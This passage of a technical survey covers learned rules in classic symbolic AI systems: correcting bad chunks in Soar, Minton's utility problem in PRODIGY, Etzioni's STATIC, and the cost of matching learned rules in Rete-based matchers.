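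Even a chunk with the right conditions can go out of date when the instruction changes. If the teacher decides that cans should go in the cupboard, the robot can store the new instruction. But the chunk still sends each can to the pantry before an impasse can arise, so the robot never recalls the new instruction. Anderson stored instructions as facts so that a learner could notice when one was wrong, and the robot loses much of that protection once it acts on the chunk. Suppressing the chunk would expose the change, because the robot would then deliberate with the new instruction, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

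### Overriding a bad rule

A Soar agent cannot simply edit a chunk that turns out to be wrong, because chunking only adds rules. Laird (1988) pointed out in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* that chunking neither modifies existing rules nor analyses the contents of long-term memory. Rosenbloom and Aasman add that the agent can run its rules but cannot examine them, so it cannot search them for the cause of a mistake.

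Laird's solution was to correct the agent's decisions and leave the bad rule in place. He demonstrated this for control knowledge, which guides the choice of operator, and presented extensions for other kinds of knowledge. The agent can make the corrections alongside its normal processing, and the method requires no change to Soar.

Soar's preferences allow this kind of correction. Suppose the delivery robot has a chunk that makes it prefer the bridge to the tunnel in any weather. After skidding on the ice, it reconsiders in a substate and returns a preference that rejects the bridge. If the reasoning tested for ice, Soar learns a second chunk that rejects the bridge when it is icy. On the next icy day, both chunks fire. Soar removes rejected operators before it compares the remaining ones, so the robot takes the tunnel. On other days, only the first chunk fires, and the robot takes the bridge.

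Rosenbloom and Aasman give an example of correcting old knowledge by adding rules. Their agent must learn which objects count as "good". The first good object is a large square on wheels. The agent stores a rule that recalls every category that might belong in the definition: wheeled, mobile or any mobility; square, regular, polygon or any shape; large or any size. The next good object is a large ellipse on tracks. The agent compares it with the recalled list and learns four rules, which reject "wheeled", "square", "regular" and "polygon".

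From then on, all five rules fire whenever the agent considers good objects. The original rule still recalls the whole list, and the other four remove the categories that no longer fit. A third example, a large stationary rectangle that is not good, leads to a rule that rejects "any mobility". The definition now requires a good object to be mobile, although the agent never changed its original rule.

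Some limits on overriding follow from the way Soar combines preferences. A new rule can reject an operator that a bad rule merely prefers, and it can require one that a bad rule rejects. But if the bad rule requires the wrong operator, requiring the right one or prohibiting the wrong one causes an impasse, which lasts until one of the conflicting preferences goes away. A chunk that sends a command directly to the environment is also hard to override, because the agent makes no further choice of operator before the command is sent. To stop the command, the agent has to avoid selecting the operator that triggers the chunk, which may also prevent useful actions.

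The agent also needs a reason to reconsider. A bad chunk removes the impasse that would have prompted deliberation, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a failed action or a warning from a person. If the domain theory is wrong, deliberating again will only reproduce the mistake. *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird et al., 1990) describes a technique for correcting and extending the domain theory with guidance from outside. Chunking is its only learning mechanism, and the demonstration used a robot arm and a camera to move real blocks.

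Corrective rules are also chunks, so they can contain the same kinds of errors as any other chunk. For example, if the robot's reasoning about the skid left out the ice, the new chunk would reject the bridge in any weather. Even a perfect correction leaves the bad rule in place, so Soar has to match both from then on.

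## When learned rules slow a system down: Minton's utility problem

An agent has to match every rule it learns, including corrective rules and rules that rarely apply. In the 1980s Steven Minton, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, found that this extra work could cancel the benefit of learning. He was working on PRODIGY, a planner that learned control rules, which select, reject or prefer options during search. PRODIGY could take longer to solve problems after learning than before, even though its rules were correct. Researchers came to call this the utility problem.

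In *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, Francis and Ram traced the slowdown to the planner matching all its control rules against the current situation at every step of the search. A rule about stacking blocks might help at one step in fifty, but the planner has to test it at all fifty.

### What a rule is worth

Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, weighed the benefits of learned control knowledge against the cost of testing it. His measure for a single rule is:

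utility = (average savings × frequency of application) − average match cost

The average savings are the search time the planner avoids each time the rule applies. The frequency of application is the proportion of tests in which the rule's conditions hold. The planner incurs the match cost on every test, so the average match cost includes tests that fail.

Suppose a rule takes 10 milliseconds to test, applies in 5% of tests and saves 300 milliseconds each time it applies. In 1,000 tests, it applies 50 times and saves 15 seconds, while testing it takes 10 seconds, so the planner gains 5 seconds. If the rule took 20 milliseconds to test, the planner would lose 5 seconds, even though the rule would be just as correct and would save just as much each time it applied. To break even, the rule must apply in about 3.3% of tests if each test takes 10 milliseconds, and in about 6.7% if each takes 20.

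Minton proposed this measure to replace the operationality criterion of Mitchell and colleagues. In *Book Review Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of the book based on Minton's thesis, Zito-Wolf (1991) explains why Minton thought a list of permitted terms was inadequate. Such a list ensures that the agent can evaluate each condition directly, but it doesn't account for how much computation the whole rule takes, so a rule made entirely of permitted terms can still have negative utility.

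The same rule can be worth keeping in one setting and not in another. If the planner moved to a different mix of problems and the rule above applied in only 2% of tests, it would slow the planner by an average of 4 milliseconds per test, even with the lower match time. A rule's value also depends on the other rules in the store. If two rules reject the same options, either is worth having alone, but adding the second saves no search and gives the planner another rule to test. *COMPOSER*, which describes a later learning system, therefore defines utility as the change that results from adding a rule to a particular planner.

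### How the cost overtakes the savings

Francis and Ram worked out when a whole store of control rules becomes a burden. Suppose that before learning the planner visits *C* situations on the way to a solution and spends time *R*ₒ at each one retrieving the available operators. After learning it visits only *C*′ situations, but it also spends time *R*꜀ at each one matching control rules. Learning has made the planner slower if:

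*C*′ × *R*꜀ > (*C* − *C*′) × *R*ₒ

For example, suppose the rules cut the search from 1,000 situations to 100, and retrieving the operators takes 1 millisecond per situation. The planner saves 900 milliseconds by avoiding 900 situations, but it is slower overall if matching the rules takes more than 9 milliseconds at each of the remaining 100. If each rule takes 0.05 milliseconds to test, that happens with more than 180 rules.

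Better rules raise the limit but can't remove it. If the solution has ten steps, the planner must still visit ten situations even with perfect rules, so the rules can save at most 990 milliseconds. In this example, matching would take up all of that time once the planner had 1,980 rules. The possible savings on a problem are bounded, but Francis and Ram assume that matching time on an ordinary serial computer grows in proportion to the number of rules.

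A planner may never reach the limit if it stops learning after a small set of useful rules, or if its matching time grows more slowly than its store of rules. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes this cumulative slowdown from the expensive-rule problem, in which a single rule takes so long to match that it slows the system by itself.

The slowdown comes largely from matching the learned rules at every step. Case-based reasoners, which store whole solved problems, retrieve one similar case at the start and then adapt it. With the figures above, such a system could spend up to 900 milliseconds on its single retrieval before it lost the benefit of learning. Francis and Ram concluded that case-based systems are less prone to the utility problem, although they assumed that a step of adaptation takes about as long as a step of ordinary search.

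### PRODIGY's four decisions

Jaime Carbonell and Minton conceived PRODIGY to study learning in planners. According to *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995), the two thought such learning meaningless unless it measurably improved performance. PRODIGY describes actions much as STRIPS does and works backwards from its goals. It looks for an operator that would achieve a goal, then adopts any unmet preconditions of that operator as further goals.

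Suppose three blocks stand on a table and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. PRODIGY makes four kinds of decision:

- It chooses a node, which is a partly explored situation with its remaining goals.
- It chooses one of those goals, such as having B on C.
- It chooses an operator that could achieve the goal, such as stacking one block on another.
- It chooses bindings, which are the particular objects that fill the operator's variables.

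A control rule can select, reject or prefer an option at any of these decisions, which gives 12 types of rule. According to Carbonell, Gil and colleagues (1990) in *Designing an Integrated Architecture*, PRODIGY first uses selection rules to narrow the options to a subset, or keeps them all if no selection rule applies. Rejection rules then remove some of these, and preference rules rank the rest. If the best option fails, PRODIGY backtracks and tries the next best.

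When no control rule applies, PRODIGY makes a quick, arbitrary choice, whereas a Soar agent would reach an impasse and deliberate. If the choice is wrong and causes a lot of backtracking, PRODIGY tries to learn the rule that would have prevented it. Carbonell and colleagues defended this design by arguing that a planner shouldn't try to be clever without knowledge. Any decision that matters should eventually have control rules to guide it.

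Control rules can also change which plan PRODIGY produces, because the system returns the first solution it finds. Carbonell and colleagues mention rules that steer the planner towards plans that are more reliable or need fewer resources to carry out. Minton's formula measures only time, so it would undervalue a rule that slowed the search slightly but led to much better plans.

### Learning from failure

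While most explanation-based systems of the time learned from solutions, PRODIGY also learned from mistakes. In *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, Minton and Carbonell (1987) gave it explicit target concepts for several kinds of event in its search, and a theory of both the domain and the planner. The theory of the planner allowed PRODIGY to prove statements such as "this choice fails", which do not follow from facts about the domain alone. Zito-Wolf thought planners were an especially good subject for explanation-based learning because people design them and can therefore write down how they work.

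There are four target concepts. The examples below are simple ones from the blocks world.

| What PRODIGY explains | What it learns to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A choice led to a solution | Prefer that choice | To free the lower of two blocks, prefer lifting the upper one |
| A choice was bound to fail | Reject that choice | Don't stack a block on itself |
| A choice undid a goal or precondition that already held | Prefer an alternative | To get A on B and B on C, put B on C first |
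| Every choice but one failed | Select the remaining choice | To lift a block off another block, select the operator that does so, because the other lifting operator works only from the table |

PRODIGY learns a preference from goal interference because some interference is unavoidable, and a rule that rejected every choice causing it could leave the planner with no options. Learning from goal interference was especially important in the first version of PRODIGY, which could not interleave steps for different goals, so choosing the wrong goal first could force it to undo its own work.

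Minton himself gave "Don't try to stack a block on itself" as an example of a useful rule learned from failure. The mistake is easier to make than it sounds. Suppose PRODIGY's gripper is holding block A and the goal is to empty the gripper. Stacking A on another block would achieve this, so PRODIGY has to choose which block to put it on, and the operator's definition may not exclude A itself. An explanation of the failure could go as follows:

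1. Stacking requires the gripper to hold the upper block, and it requires the lower block to be clear.
2. A block in the gripper is not clear.
3. If both blocks are A, the two preconditions can never hold at the same time.
4. PRODIGY can't apply an operator whose preconditions can never hold together, so the choice fails.

The explanation depends only on the fact that one block fills both places. PRODIGY can therefore drop the name of the block, the positions of the other blocks and the rest of the problem. The rule takes little computation to test, since it only compares two bindings, and it can apply in any problem that involves stacking.

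PRODIGY generalizes an explanation using a procedure that Minton called explanation-based specialization. It gives results equivalent to those of goal regression, but Zito-Wolf found it easier to understand and implement. It also makes it clear why the rule is correct, because each step produces a special case of the target concept, here "these bindings fail". Minton proved that the procedure finds the most general rule that keeps the structure of the original explanation.

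### Choosing, compressing and monitoring

PRODIGY could learn 16 kinds of thing from a search, one for each pairing of its four target concepts with its four kinds of decision. A long search contains many examples of each, so PRODIGY reduced the overhead of learning at three stages.

Before generalizing, PRODIGY picked promising examples from its record of the search. It used rules of thumb to discard the rest, including any example that another already covered. Zito-Wolf pointed out that these rules of thumb were the same in every domain, so they were not guaranteed to find adequate examples in a new domain.

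PRODIGY then compressed each new rule. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the effectiveness of explanation based learning*, had warned that explanation-based methods can produce complex expressions that take a lot of computation to use. The compressor simplified them by partial evaluation and by applying facts about the domain. If a rule tested that A is on B and that A is not on the table, the compressor could drop the second test, given the fact that a block can be in only one place. PRODIGY also merged rules that had the same conclusion, which could turn several specific rules into one more general rule.

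Someone had to supply those facts about the domain, and Zito-Wolf complained that Minton had not measured how much PRODIGY depended on them. Minton (1991), in *A Reply to Zito-Wolf's Book Review of Learning Search Control Knowledge*, answered that he had measured this, though briefly and only for the blocks world. Without the facts, PRODIGY's performance after learning was about 30% worse but still significantly better than without learning. Only a third of the learned rules benefited from the facts, and those rules became 19% smaller on average. Making some rules modestly smaller therefore improved the whole system considerably, as one would expect when the planner tests those rules repeatedly.

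In the last stage, PRODIGY monitored the rules in use. It estimated how much time each rule saved and discarded the rule if evaluating it took more time than that. It typically kept only about 20% of the rules it had generated, although all of them were valid consequences of its theory.

Those estimates were rough. A program can time how long a rule takes to match, but it has to estimate the time saved because the search that the rule avoids never happens. *COMPOSER* criticizes PRODIGY for using a single example to estimate aspects of the distribution of problems. If that example involved an unusually long dead end, the estimated savings would be too high. Zito-Wolf raised a related problem: some of the savings that good rules would have produced can be credited to poor ones, so the monitor may discard a rule that would have been valuable without the poor rules in the store. The system in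 *COMPOSER* adopts a rule only if, with high probability, it will improve performance.

### Several hundred problems in three domains

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, on moving a robot and objects between rooms as in STRIPS, and on scheduling jobs in a machine shop. The experiments covered several hundred randomly generated problems. In each domain he divided the work into three phases:

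1. In the learning phase, PRODIGY solved selected training problems and built rules from them.
2. In the settling phase, it stopped building rules but continued to monitor the ones it had, and discarded those that did not pay.
3. In the test phase, it solved further problems, with a maximum size that increased as the phase went on.

PRODIGY solved the test problems two to three times as fast with its learned rules as without them. Minton measured time, so his results include the time spent matching the learned rules, unlike those of the early Soar experiments, which counted decision cycles. His results don't include the time spent building the rules, because PRODIGY did that only in the learning phase. An agent that rarely met similar problems again might never save enough time to make up for building them.

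PRODIGY did almost as well with learned control rules as with hand-written ones. It could therefore do much of the planner tuning that an expert would otherwise have had to do for each domain. An expert still had to describe the domain and supply the facts that the compressor used.

Minton also tested PRODIGY with parts of the learning process removed. According to Zito-Wolf, the results show that both compression and utility evaluation were critical to its performance. This is the most direct evidence in the experiments for the utility problem, because without utility evaluation the planner has additional correct knowledge but performs worse.

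In a further comparison, learned control rules did better than macro-operators in two of the three domains. A macro-operator can shorten a search considerably, but it also adds an option at every step. Suppose a planner has three operators and needs a solution of six actions. There are 729 sequences of that length. If two uses of a three-action macro-operator solve the problem, the planner has to consider only the 16 two-step sequences that four options allow. If the macro-operator doesn't help, there are 4,096 six-step sequences. Control rules reduce the number of options at each step without changing the length of the solution.

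Zito-Wolf considered the two methods complementary, because macro-operators specify what a system can do and control rules specify what it should do. He also thought that macro-operators were at a disadvantage in a system like PRODIGY, because they have to be encoded as a series of preferences, one for each action. It is hard to state when each preference should apply without referring to the macro-operator under way. Minton replied that learning from success was generally less useful in his experiments whether he encoded the results as control rules or as traditional macro-operators. The format therefore can't be the whole explanation, although other researchers had reported good results with macro-operators in other domains.

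### The missing exponential gain

A speed-up of two to three times is smaller than search theory predicts. If control rules reduce the number of options at each step, the benefit should grow rapidly with the length of the solution. The table shows the effect of reducing three options to two.

| Steps in the solution | Sequences with three options | Sequences with two options | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
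| 5 | 243 | 32 | 8 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 15 | 14,348,907 | 32,768 | 438 |

Zito-Wolf noted that the graphs in Minton's book did not clearly show this pattern, although some of the individual problems in the book did. He found it hard to extrapolate from the results because a constant factor could come from implementation details, such as how efficiently PRODIGY compressed and evaluated its rules. He suggested trying PRODIGY on a more complex problem, such as the sliding-tile puzzle with 8 or 15 tiles.

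Minton limited the time PRODIGY could spend on each problem. Without learned rules, it often reached the limit on the larger problems, and he recorded only the time up to that point. Suppose the limit were 80 seconds, and a problem took 30 seconds with learned rules but would have taken 800 without them. The real speed-up would be almost 27 times, but the recorded one would be less than three. The test problems also did not get steadily harder. Minton raised the maximum size as he went along, which he called "probably a bad decision on my part". Some later problems were therefore smaller than earlier ones, and large problems are not always difficult.

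Because of the time limit, the published speed-up probably understates the benefit on hard problems. The actual size of the benefit is unknown, because nobody knows how long the unfinished searches would have taken.

Minton also arranged the training problems in order of increasing difficulty, because PRODIGY was sensitive to both the choice and the order of problems and usually found more useful explanations for simple ones. Long or complicated searches tended to produce rules that were too specific to be worth testing. Zito-Wolf objected that a suitable sequence will not always be available, and that an agent outside the laboratory keeps learning from whatever problems it meets. He would have liked an experiment on how much the training order mattered.

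### Failures, successes and recursion

Most of the useful rules in Minton's experiments came from failures or goal interference, and few came from successful choices. Zito-Wolf took Minton's book to suggest that learning from success is inherently less effective, but he offered another explanation. PRODIGY learned from success only when a choice had contributed to a solution of the whole problem, while it had fewer restrictions on the failures it could learn from. The book also doesn't give the number of rules of each type before monitoring, so readers can't tell whether successes produced worse rules or just fewer. Zito-Wolf suggested running PRODIGY with only one type of learning at a time.

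Minton agreed that his results did not show that learning from failure is inherently better than learning from success. A macro-operator learned from success can be valuable if the agent can reuse it often. He concluded more generally that a learning method should take account of its effect on the system that uses what it learns.

In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) argued more specifically that PRODIGY's explanation-based learning (EBL) depends on finding explanations that are not recursive. A recursive explanation applies the same piece of reasoning repeatedly, each time to the result of the last.

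Suppose PRODIGY has to lift the bottom block of a tower. It can lift a block only if nothing is on it, so it first has to remove the block above, which requires removing any block above that one, and so on. If PRODIGY learns from a tower of four blocks, the explanation repeats this reasoning for each block, and the resulting rule describes a tower of exactly four. A tower of five needs another rule with more conditions.

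Recursion therefore reduces the benefit of learned rules in Minton's formula and increases the time spent matching them. If towers of two to eleven blocks are equally common, each rule applies to only a tenth of them, but the planner has to test all ten rules on every tower. The rules for tall towers also have many conditions, so they tend to be slow to match. The rule against stacking a block on itself avoids both problems because its explanation is short and does not depend on the number of blocks.

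According to Zito-Wolf, Etzioni attributed the advantage of learning from failure to its explanations, which tend not to be recursive because a single impossible condition is enough to explain a failure. Explanations of success tend to be recursive because they have to follow the plan to its end. But this is true only of some problem spaces, which happened to include Minton's three domains.

Etzioni also found that minute changes in how a problem space is written can drastically alter the effect of learning. Adding a single macro-operator to the blocks world turned PRODIGY's gain from learning into a loss. A macro-operator only combines existing actions, so it does not change which problems have solutions, but it gives the planner another way to achieve its goals. To prove that a choice fails, PRODIGY must then also show that it fails with the new operator, and this extra step can make a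 short explanation recursive.

The result limits what one can infer from Minton's experiments. Two researchers could describe the same blocks and gripper in slightly different terms, run the same learning program, and reach opposite conclusions about whether explanation-based learning is worthwhile. Etzioni's theory at least lets them predict the difference by examining the structure of the explanations before running the program.

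### STATIC: control rules without examples

If the useful explanations are short and not recursive, a program may be able to find them without examining how the planner solves problems. The conflict that prevents PRODIGY from stacking a block on itself, for example, is in the operator's definition, which requires one block to be in the gripper and the other to be clear. Etzioni's program STATIC produces control rules by analysing the definitions of a problem space in advance, without training examples.

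STATIC is close to partial evaluation, which can run forever on a recursive definition unless a solved example shows where to stop. Etzioni's theory implies that rules from the recursive parts of a definition seldom save more time than they take to match, which makes the example's protection against endless recursion less valuable.

In the 1990 experiments, STATIC matched the performance of PRODIGY/EBL in each of Minton's three problem spaces. Etzioni (1991), in *STATIC*, reported that the system acquired its control rules 26 to 77 times as fast as PRODIGY/EBL in those spaces and sped up PRODIGY by up to three times as much. Etzioni also derived a condition under which STATIC guarantees that problem-solving time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. PRODIGY/EBL's experiments could not have provided such a guarantee, because measurements on a sample of problems don't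 bound the time needed for the rest.

The control rules clearly helped PRODIGY, but in the domains where Minton had demonstrated their value, a program with no experience produced rules that were at least as good in far less time. This seriously challenges the claim that PRODIGY benefited from experience. Minton's experiments therefore support using compiled control rules much more strongly than they support learning them from examples.

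### What experience still adds

Carbonell and colleagues, whose group included Minton, treated STATIC as one of PRODIGY's learning modules. They reported that it matched explanation-based learning only in some domains. They wrote that some problem spaces do not permit purely static learning, and that in those PRODIGY still needed to learn control rules as it solved problems.

Even where STATIC can generate all the rules, the operator definitions do not determine how useful those rules are. Minton's formula includes how often a rule is applied, which depends on the problems the agent meets. Two robots with identical grippers need different rules if one builds towers and the other clears tables. A planner could get its rules from STATIC without needing experience, then monitor them in use to estimate their utility, as PRODIGY did with its own.

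In *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, Etzioni and Minton examined another weakness of learning from one example. The rule follows one particular proof, and a different proof might have given a more general rule. Suppose PRODIGY tries to put block A on itself while C is standing on A. It might explain the failure by noting that C is in the way and that it cannot move C. The resulting rule would reject the choice only when an immovable block was on top, although no block can be stacked on itself. The planner would then need more rules for the remaining cases and would have to test them all.

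PRODIGY had several methods for generalizing such rules, including logical simplification, abstraction and static analysis. Etzioni and Minton criticized all of these methods as heuristic. They recommended designing better theories of the planner, which would apply in any domain and lead to more general explanations from the start.

All these methods take the description of the domain as given. Zito-Wolf called PRODIGY's domains "simple micro-worlds" and, like Mitchell and colleagues, doubted that a complete and correct description would be available for most tasks outside them. If the description omits the fact that some blocks are too heavy for the gripper, neither STATIC nor PRODIGY/EBL can derive a rule about heavy blocks. PRODIGY had a separate module that learned by experiment when an action's result differed from the planner's prediction. This module corrected the domain description,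 and the other modules could then derive new control rules from it.

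## Making learned rules cheap to match

PRODIGY limited its matching time by discarding most of the rules it learned. An agent with a faster matcher could keep more rules without spending longer on matching. If testing a rule took a tenth of the time, the rule could apply a tenth as often and still save as much time as its tests take.

The average growth effect is the cumulative slowdown from a large number of rules. It can occur even when each rule is quick to match, so it needs a different remedy from the problem where a single slow-to-match rule can slow an agent by itself.

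### How Rete stores partial matches

Most rule engines, including Soar's, use some version of Rete, a matching algorithm that Charles Forgy published in 1982. Rete keeps its intermediate results and updates them when working memory changes. Working memory usually changes only a little from one cycle to the next, so this avoids most of the work of matching from scratch each time.

Kim and Rosenbloom, in a 1996 paper on the cost of learned rules, illustrate this with a small rule. In terms of a robot, it has three conditions: the robot is at *x*, *y* is next to *x*, and *y* is a goal point. Working memory holds six facts:

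- The robot is at L1.
- L2 is next to L1.
- L3 is next to L1.
- L3 is next to L2.
- L2 is a goal point.
- L4 is a goal point.

Rete first sorts the facts by the condition they could satisfy, with one for the first condition, three for the second and two for the third. It then joins the conditions in order. The robot's position fits two of the three facts about neighbours, which gives partial matches with *y* = L2 and *y* = L3. Of these two values, only L2 is a goal point, so only the match with *y* = L2 becomes complete.

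Rete stores the partial match for L3 even though it has not yet led to a complete match. If L3 later becomes a goal point, Rete compares that one new fact with the stored partial matches and immediately finds a second complete match. Rules that begin with the same conditions can share the partial matches for those conditions, so Rete computes those matches only once.

Researchers often measure the work of matching by counting partial matches, which they call tokens. The time per token is roughly constant, and the count does not depend on the computer. The example needs four tokens across all stages: one for the robot's position, two for the neighbours and one for the goal point.

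The stored partial matches can also take up a huge amount of memory. A rule with *K* conditions can have up to *N*^*K* matches in a working memory of *N* elements. *CORGI* (Weitekamp, 2025) gives the example of a rule that picks any five objects from a working memory of 100. There are 100^5, or ten billion, combinations. At 8 bytes for each object in a combination, Rete would need 400 gigabytes to store them.

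### One rule, thousands of routes

Even a more selective learned rule can be slow to match. Suppose an agent moves on a large grid where every cell has four neighbours. After reaching a goal six moves away, it learns a rule that follows six links: if the agent is at *x*₀, *x*₁ is next to *x*₀, *x*₂ is next to *x*₁, and so on up to *x*₆, which is the goal, then move to *x*₁. Far from the edges, matching the links produces the following numbers.

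| Links followed | Partial matches | Different cells where they end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 25 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 36 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 49 |

Only 85 cells lie within six steps of the agent, but Rete stores 5,460 partial matches, 4,096 of which are routes of six links. Many of the routes double back or reach the same cell by taking the same steps in a different order. Rete has to treat them as different matches because the variables between *x*₀ and *x*₆ have different values.

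Reasoning one step at a time would take far less work. If the agent recorded each cell it could reach as a fact in working memory, it would store each cell only once, however many routes led to it. After two steps, it would have nine cells to extend instead of 16 routes. Over all six steps, it would extend 91 cells along four links each, for 364 combinations. An agent with rules that pointed it towards the goal would need even fewer, because it would examine four neighbours at each of only six cells.

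The learned rule therefore replaces six decisions with one but can make the agent slower. It would look like an improvement in an experiment that counted only decision cycles, as the early Soar experiments did.

A rule in Kim and Rosenbloom's later article, *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, shows the same growth in a running system. As the matcher followed the rule's six links, the number of partial matches went from 4 to 16, 64, 255, 1,011 and 3,989. The last three counts are just short of powers of four, probably because some routes ran into the edge of the grid. Of the 3,989 routes, 225 ended at the goal, and any one of those 225 would have justified the move.

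### Allowing one value per attribute

Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom studied such rules in 1990 and called them expensive chunks. Tasks known to produce them include finding a path on a grid, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and filling a magic square.

To reduce the work of matching, Tambe and his colleagues allowed each attribute of an object in Soar's working memory only one value. Without this restriction, a cell on the grid can have an attribute called "next" with four values, one for each neighbour, and every condition that tests "next" can multiply the number of partial matches by four. The designer has to give each cell four attributes instead, such as "up", "down", "left" and "right". A rule that matches the path right, right, up then has only one cell to check at each step.

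Under this restriction, a rule that follows six links needs at most six partial matches for those links. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* explains that, even in the worst case, the work needed to match a rule is bounded by a linear function of the rule's size, whether the agent learned the rule or a programmer wrote it. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Production Systems with Linear-Time Match*, Tambe and Kalp (1992) used the restriction to design Uni-Rete, a specialized version of Rete.

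Allowing only one value per attribute leads to more rules, each of them narrower. The unrestricted rule covers every goal that six links can reach, whereas a rule learned under the restriction has to specify a particular sequence of six directions, and there are 4,096 of those. An agent would learn only the rules it needed, but it would have to deliberate again whenever the goal lay along a new sequence. A designer would also need four rules instead of one to propose moves to neighbouring cells. Sets are harder to represent too. A truck can't have three boxes as values of "carries", so the designer might have to link the boxes in a chain.

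The restriction reduces one source of slowdown but may increase the other, because an agent with narrow rules has to store more of them.

### Where learning adds to the cost

Kim and Rosenbloom looked for a remedy that did not change the representation. They called a learned rule expensive if using it takes more computation than the problem solving it came from. Since the rule and the problem solving produce the same result from the same facts, they suspected that the learning procedure itself added the extra computation.

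To test this, they divided learning into a series of transformations and measured the match cost after each one. The intermediate structures were partly records of problem solving and partly rules, so they had to extend the matcher to run them. They used a version of Soar that replaced chunking with a more standard form of explanation-based learning, based on EGGS, so the results were easier to apply to other systems.

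The main example is an agent that has to get from point A to point C on a small grid. It has four rules: one proposes a move to every adjacent point, one prefers the point on the right, one carries out the chosen move, and one detects that the agent has arrived. The agent moves right to B, then right again to C.

| Stage of learning | Effect | Partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem solving | – | 16 |
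| Remove rule firings that did not contribute | There are none in this example | 16 |
| Remove search control | The matcher follows moves that the agent had rejected | 20 |
| Generalize the variables | No extra work | 20 |
| Merge the rules into one | Routes to the same point remain separate | 22 |
| Put the conditions in a single sequence | The order of the joins changes | 16, or 6 in the best order |

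The first increase comes from leaving search control out of the explanation, which PRODIGY and Soar do to make their rules more general. This can make a rule incorrect, as with the delivery robot's bridge. It can also make a correct rule slow, as in the grid example, where the matcher follows the route through D when testing the rule, although the agent never explored that route.

The difference is small on this problem but grows rapidly with distance. With good search control, the agent can find a path by deliberation in time proportional to the path's length. The time to match the learned rule grows exponentially with that length, because the matcher searches every path that long without the search-control knowledge the agent used when deliberating.

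Merging the rules causes the second increase. Six two-move routes lead from A, but they reach only four points. During problem solving, working memory holds one fact for each point, and the next rule matches those four facts. The merged rule does not create these facts, so it carries all six routes forward to its next condition.

The effect of putting the conditions in a single sequence is less predictable. Rete normally needs such a sequence, while the original reasoning has a branching structure. Suppose five streets lead from A to five cafés, each by way of one junction, and four lanes lead to four banks in the same way. One rule finds the cafés, another finds the banks, and a third pairs every café with every bank. In an abstract example with these numbers, *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* compares the cost of the separate rules with that of one merged rule:

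| Part of the match | Separate rules | One sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Find the junctions and cafés | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Find the corners and banks | 4 + 4 | 20 + 20 |
| Pair the cafés with the banks | 5 + 20 | – |
| Total | 43 | 50 |

In the single sequence, the matcher looks for the four banks again for each of the five cafés. Two other orders needed 48 and 64 partial matches. The 1996 paper lists other causes of extra matching work at this stage. For example, the original rules may have shared conditions that the merged rule has to match separately.

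The last transformation can also help. In the trip from A to C, it reduced the count from 22 to 16. The best order of conditions would have reduced it to 6, well below what the original problem solving took. Soar orders the conditions by a rule of thumb because finding the best order can take a lot of computation.

### Rules that cost no more than the reasoning they replace

Kim and Rosenbloom concluded that learning had discarded too much information, even though the information was not needed for a correct answer. They changed the procedure in three ways:

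1. It keeps the search-control rules in the explanation, so the matcher follows only the path that the agent actually took.
2. It merges partial matches that differ only in ways that later conditions don't use. The six routes to four points become four partial matches.
3. It keeps the branching structure of the explanation, so the matcher can find the cafés and the banks independently before it pairs them.

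They proved that, in the situation where the agent learned it, a rule built this way never needs more partial matches than the original problem solving did. This is because every part of the new rule corresponds to a separate rule firing in the original episode, and each condition is tested against no more facts or merged partial matches than it was then. On the trip from A to C, the number of partial matches stays at 16 throughout.

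Unlike the guarantee from single-valued attributes, this one is relative to the original reasoning, so if that reasoning took an hour, matching the learned rule might too. The guarantee is still valuable for an agent that has to act in real time without supervision. Even if learning usually speeds such an agent up, one rule that is slow to match could stop it at a critical moment. Before there was any bound on match time, the only safe choice was to turn learning off.

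Kim and Rosenbloom also timed the system, because a theorem about partial matches does not show how much time the agent saves. The table compares the system using each kind of learned rule with the same system without learning.

| Task | Ordinary learned rules | Corrected rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, paths of six steps | 8 times as long | Less than half the time |
| Grid, paths of seven steps | About 80 times as long | Less than half the time |
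| Two queens on a 3 × 3 board | About the same time | About a quarter to a third of the time |
| Three queens on a 4 × 4 board | More than 10 times as long | About a quarter to a third of the time |
| Four queens on a 4 × 4 board | Ran out of memory while learning | About a quarter to a third of the time |
| Magic square, 3 × 3 | Could not finish learning | About half the time |

With ordinary rules, adding one step to the path increased the slowdown about tenfold. On the four-queens problem, a single rule generated more than eight million partial matches before memory ran out.

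The 1996 paper isolates the effect of the explanation's structure. Both kinds of learned rule in its experiments included search control, but only one kept the branching structure. On twelve grid problems with three-step paths, the agent took an average of 0.46 seconds without learning, 1.42 seconds with rules in a single sequence and 0.34 seconds with structured rules. Search control alone therefore did not prevent a slowdown.

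For the magic square, the same paper reports a drop from 4.51 to 0.50 seconds per subproblem, a ninefold gain, while the later article found only a twofold gain. The sizes of these gains evidently depend on details of the experiment. The researchers also chose tasks already known to produce rules that are slow to match. Their results are good evidence that the corrections work on such rules, but they don't show how often an ordinary agent would learn one. Kim's 1996 thesis, also called *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, extends the analysis to Soar's own chunking mechanism and claims consistent savings only "for the domains investigated".

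The proof also does not cover rules that Soar's architecture makes over-general, or rules that apply in a new situation where the agent might otherwise have used a quicker method. Kim and Rosenbloom compared the second case to the Einstellung effect, in which practised students overlook a shorter proof. They had not yet seen this cause trouble in their system.

The corrected rules also have practical drawbacks. They apply in fewer situations, because they include the conditions that guided the original search, and they are much harder to read. A rule for the grid task becomes a deeply nested list of conditions, some of them repeated because the original reasoning used them several times. Kim and Rosenbloom suggested showing people a simplified version in a single sequence, which would preserve the rule's content but hide the structure that makes it fast.

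### Storing pairs instead of combinations

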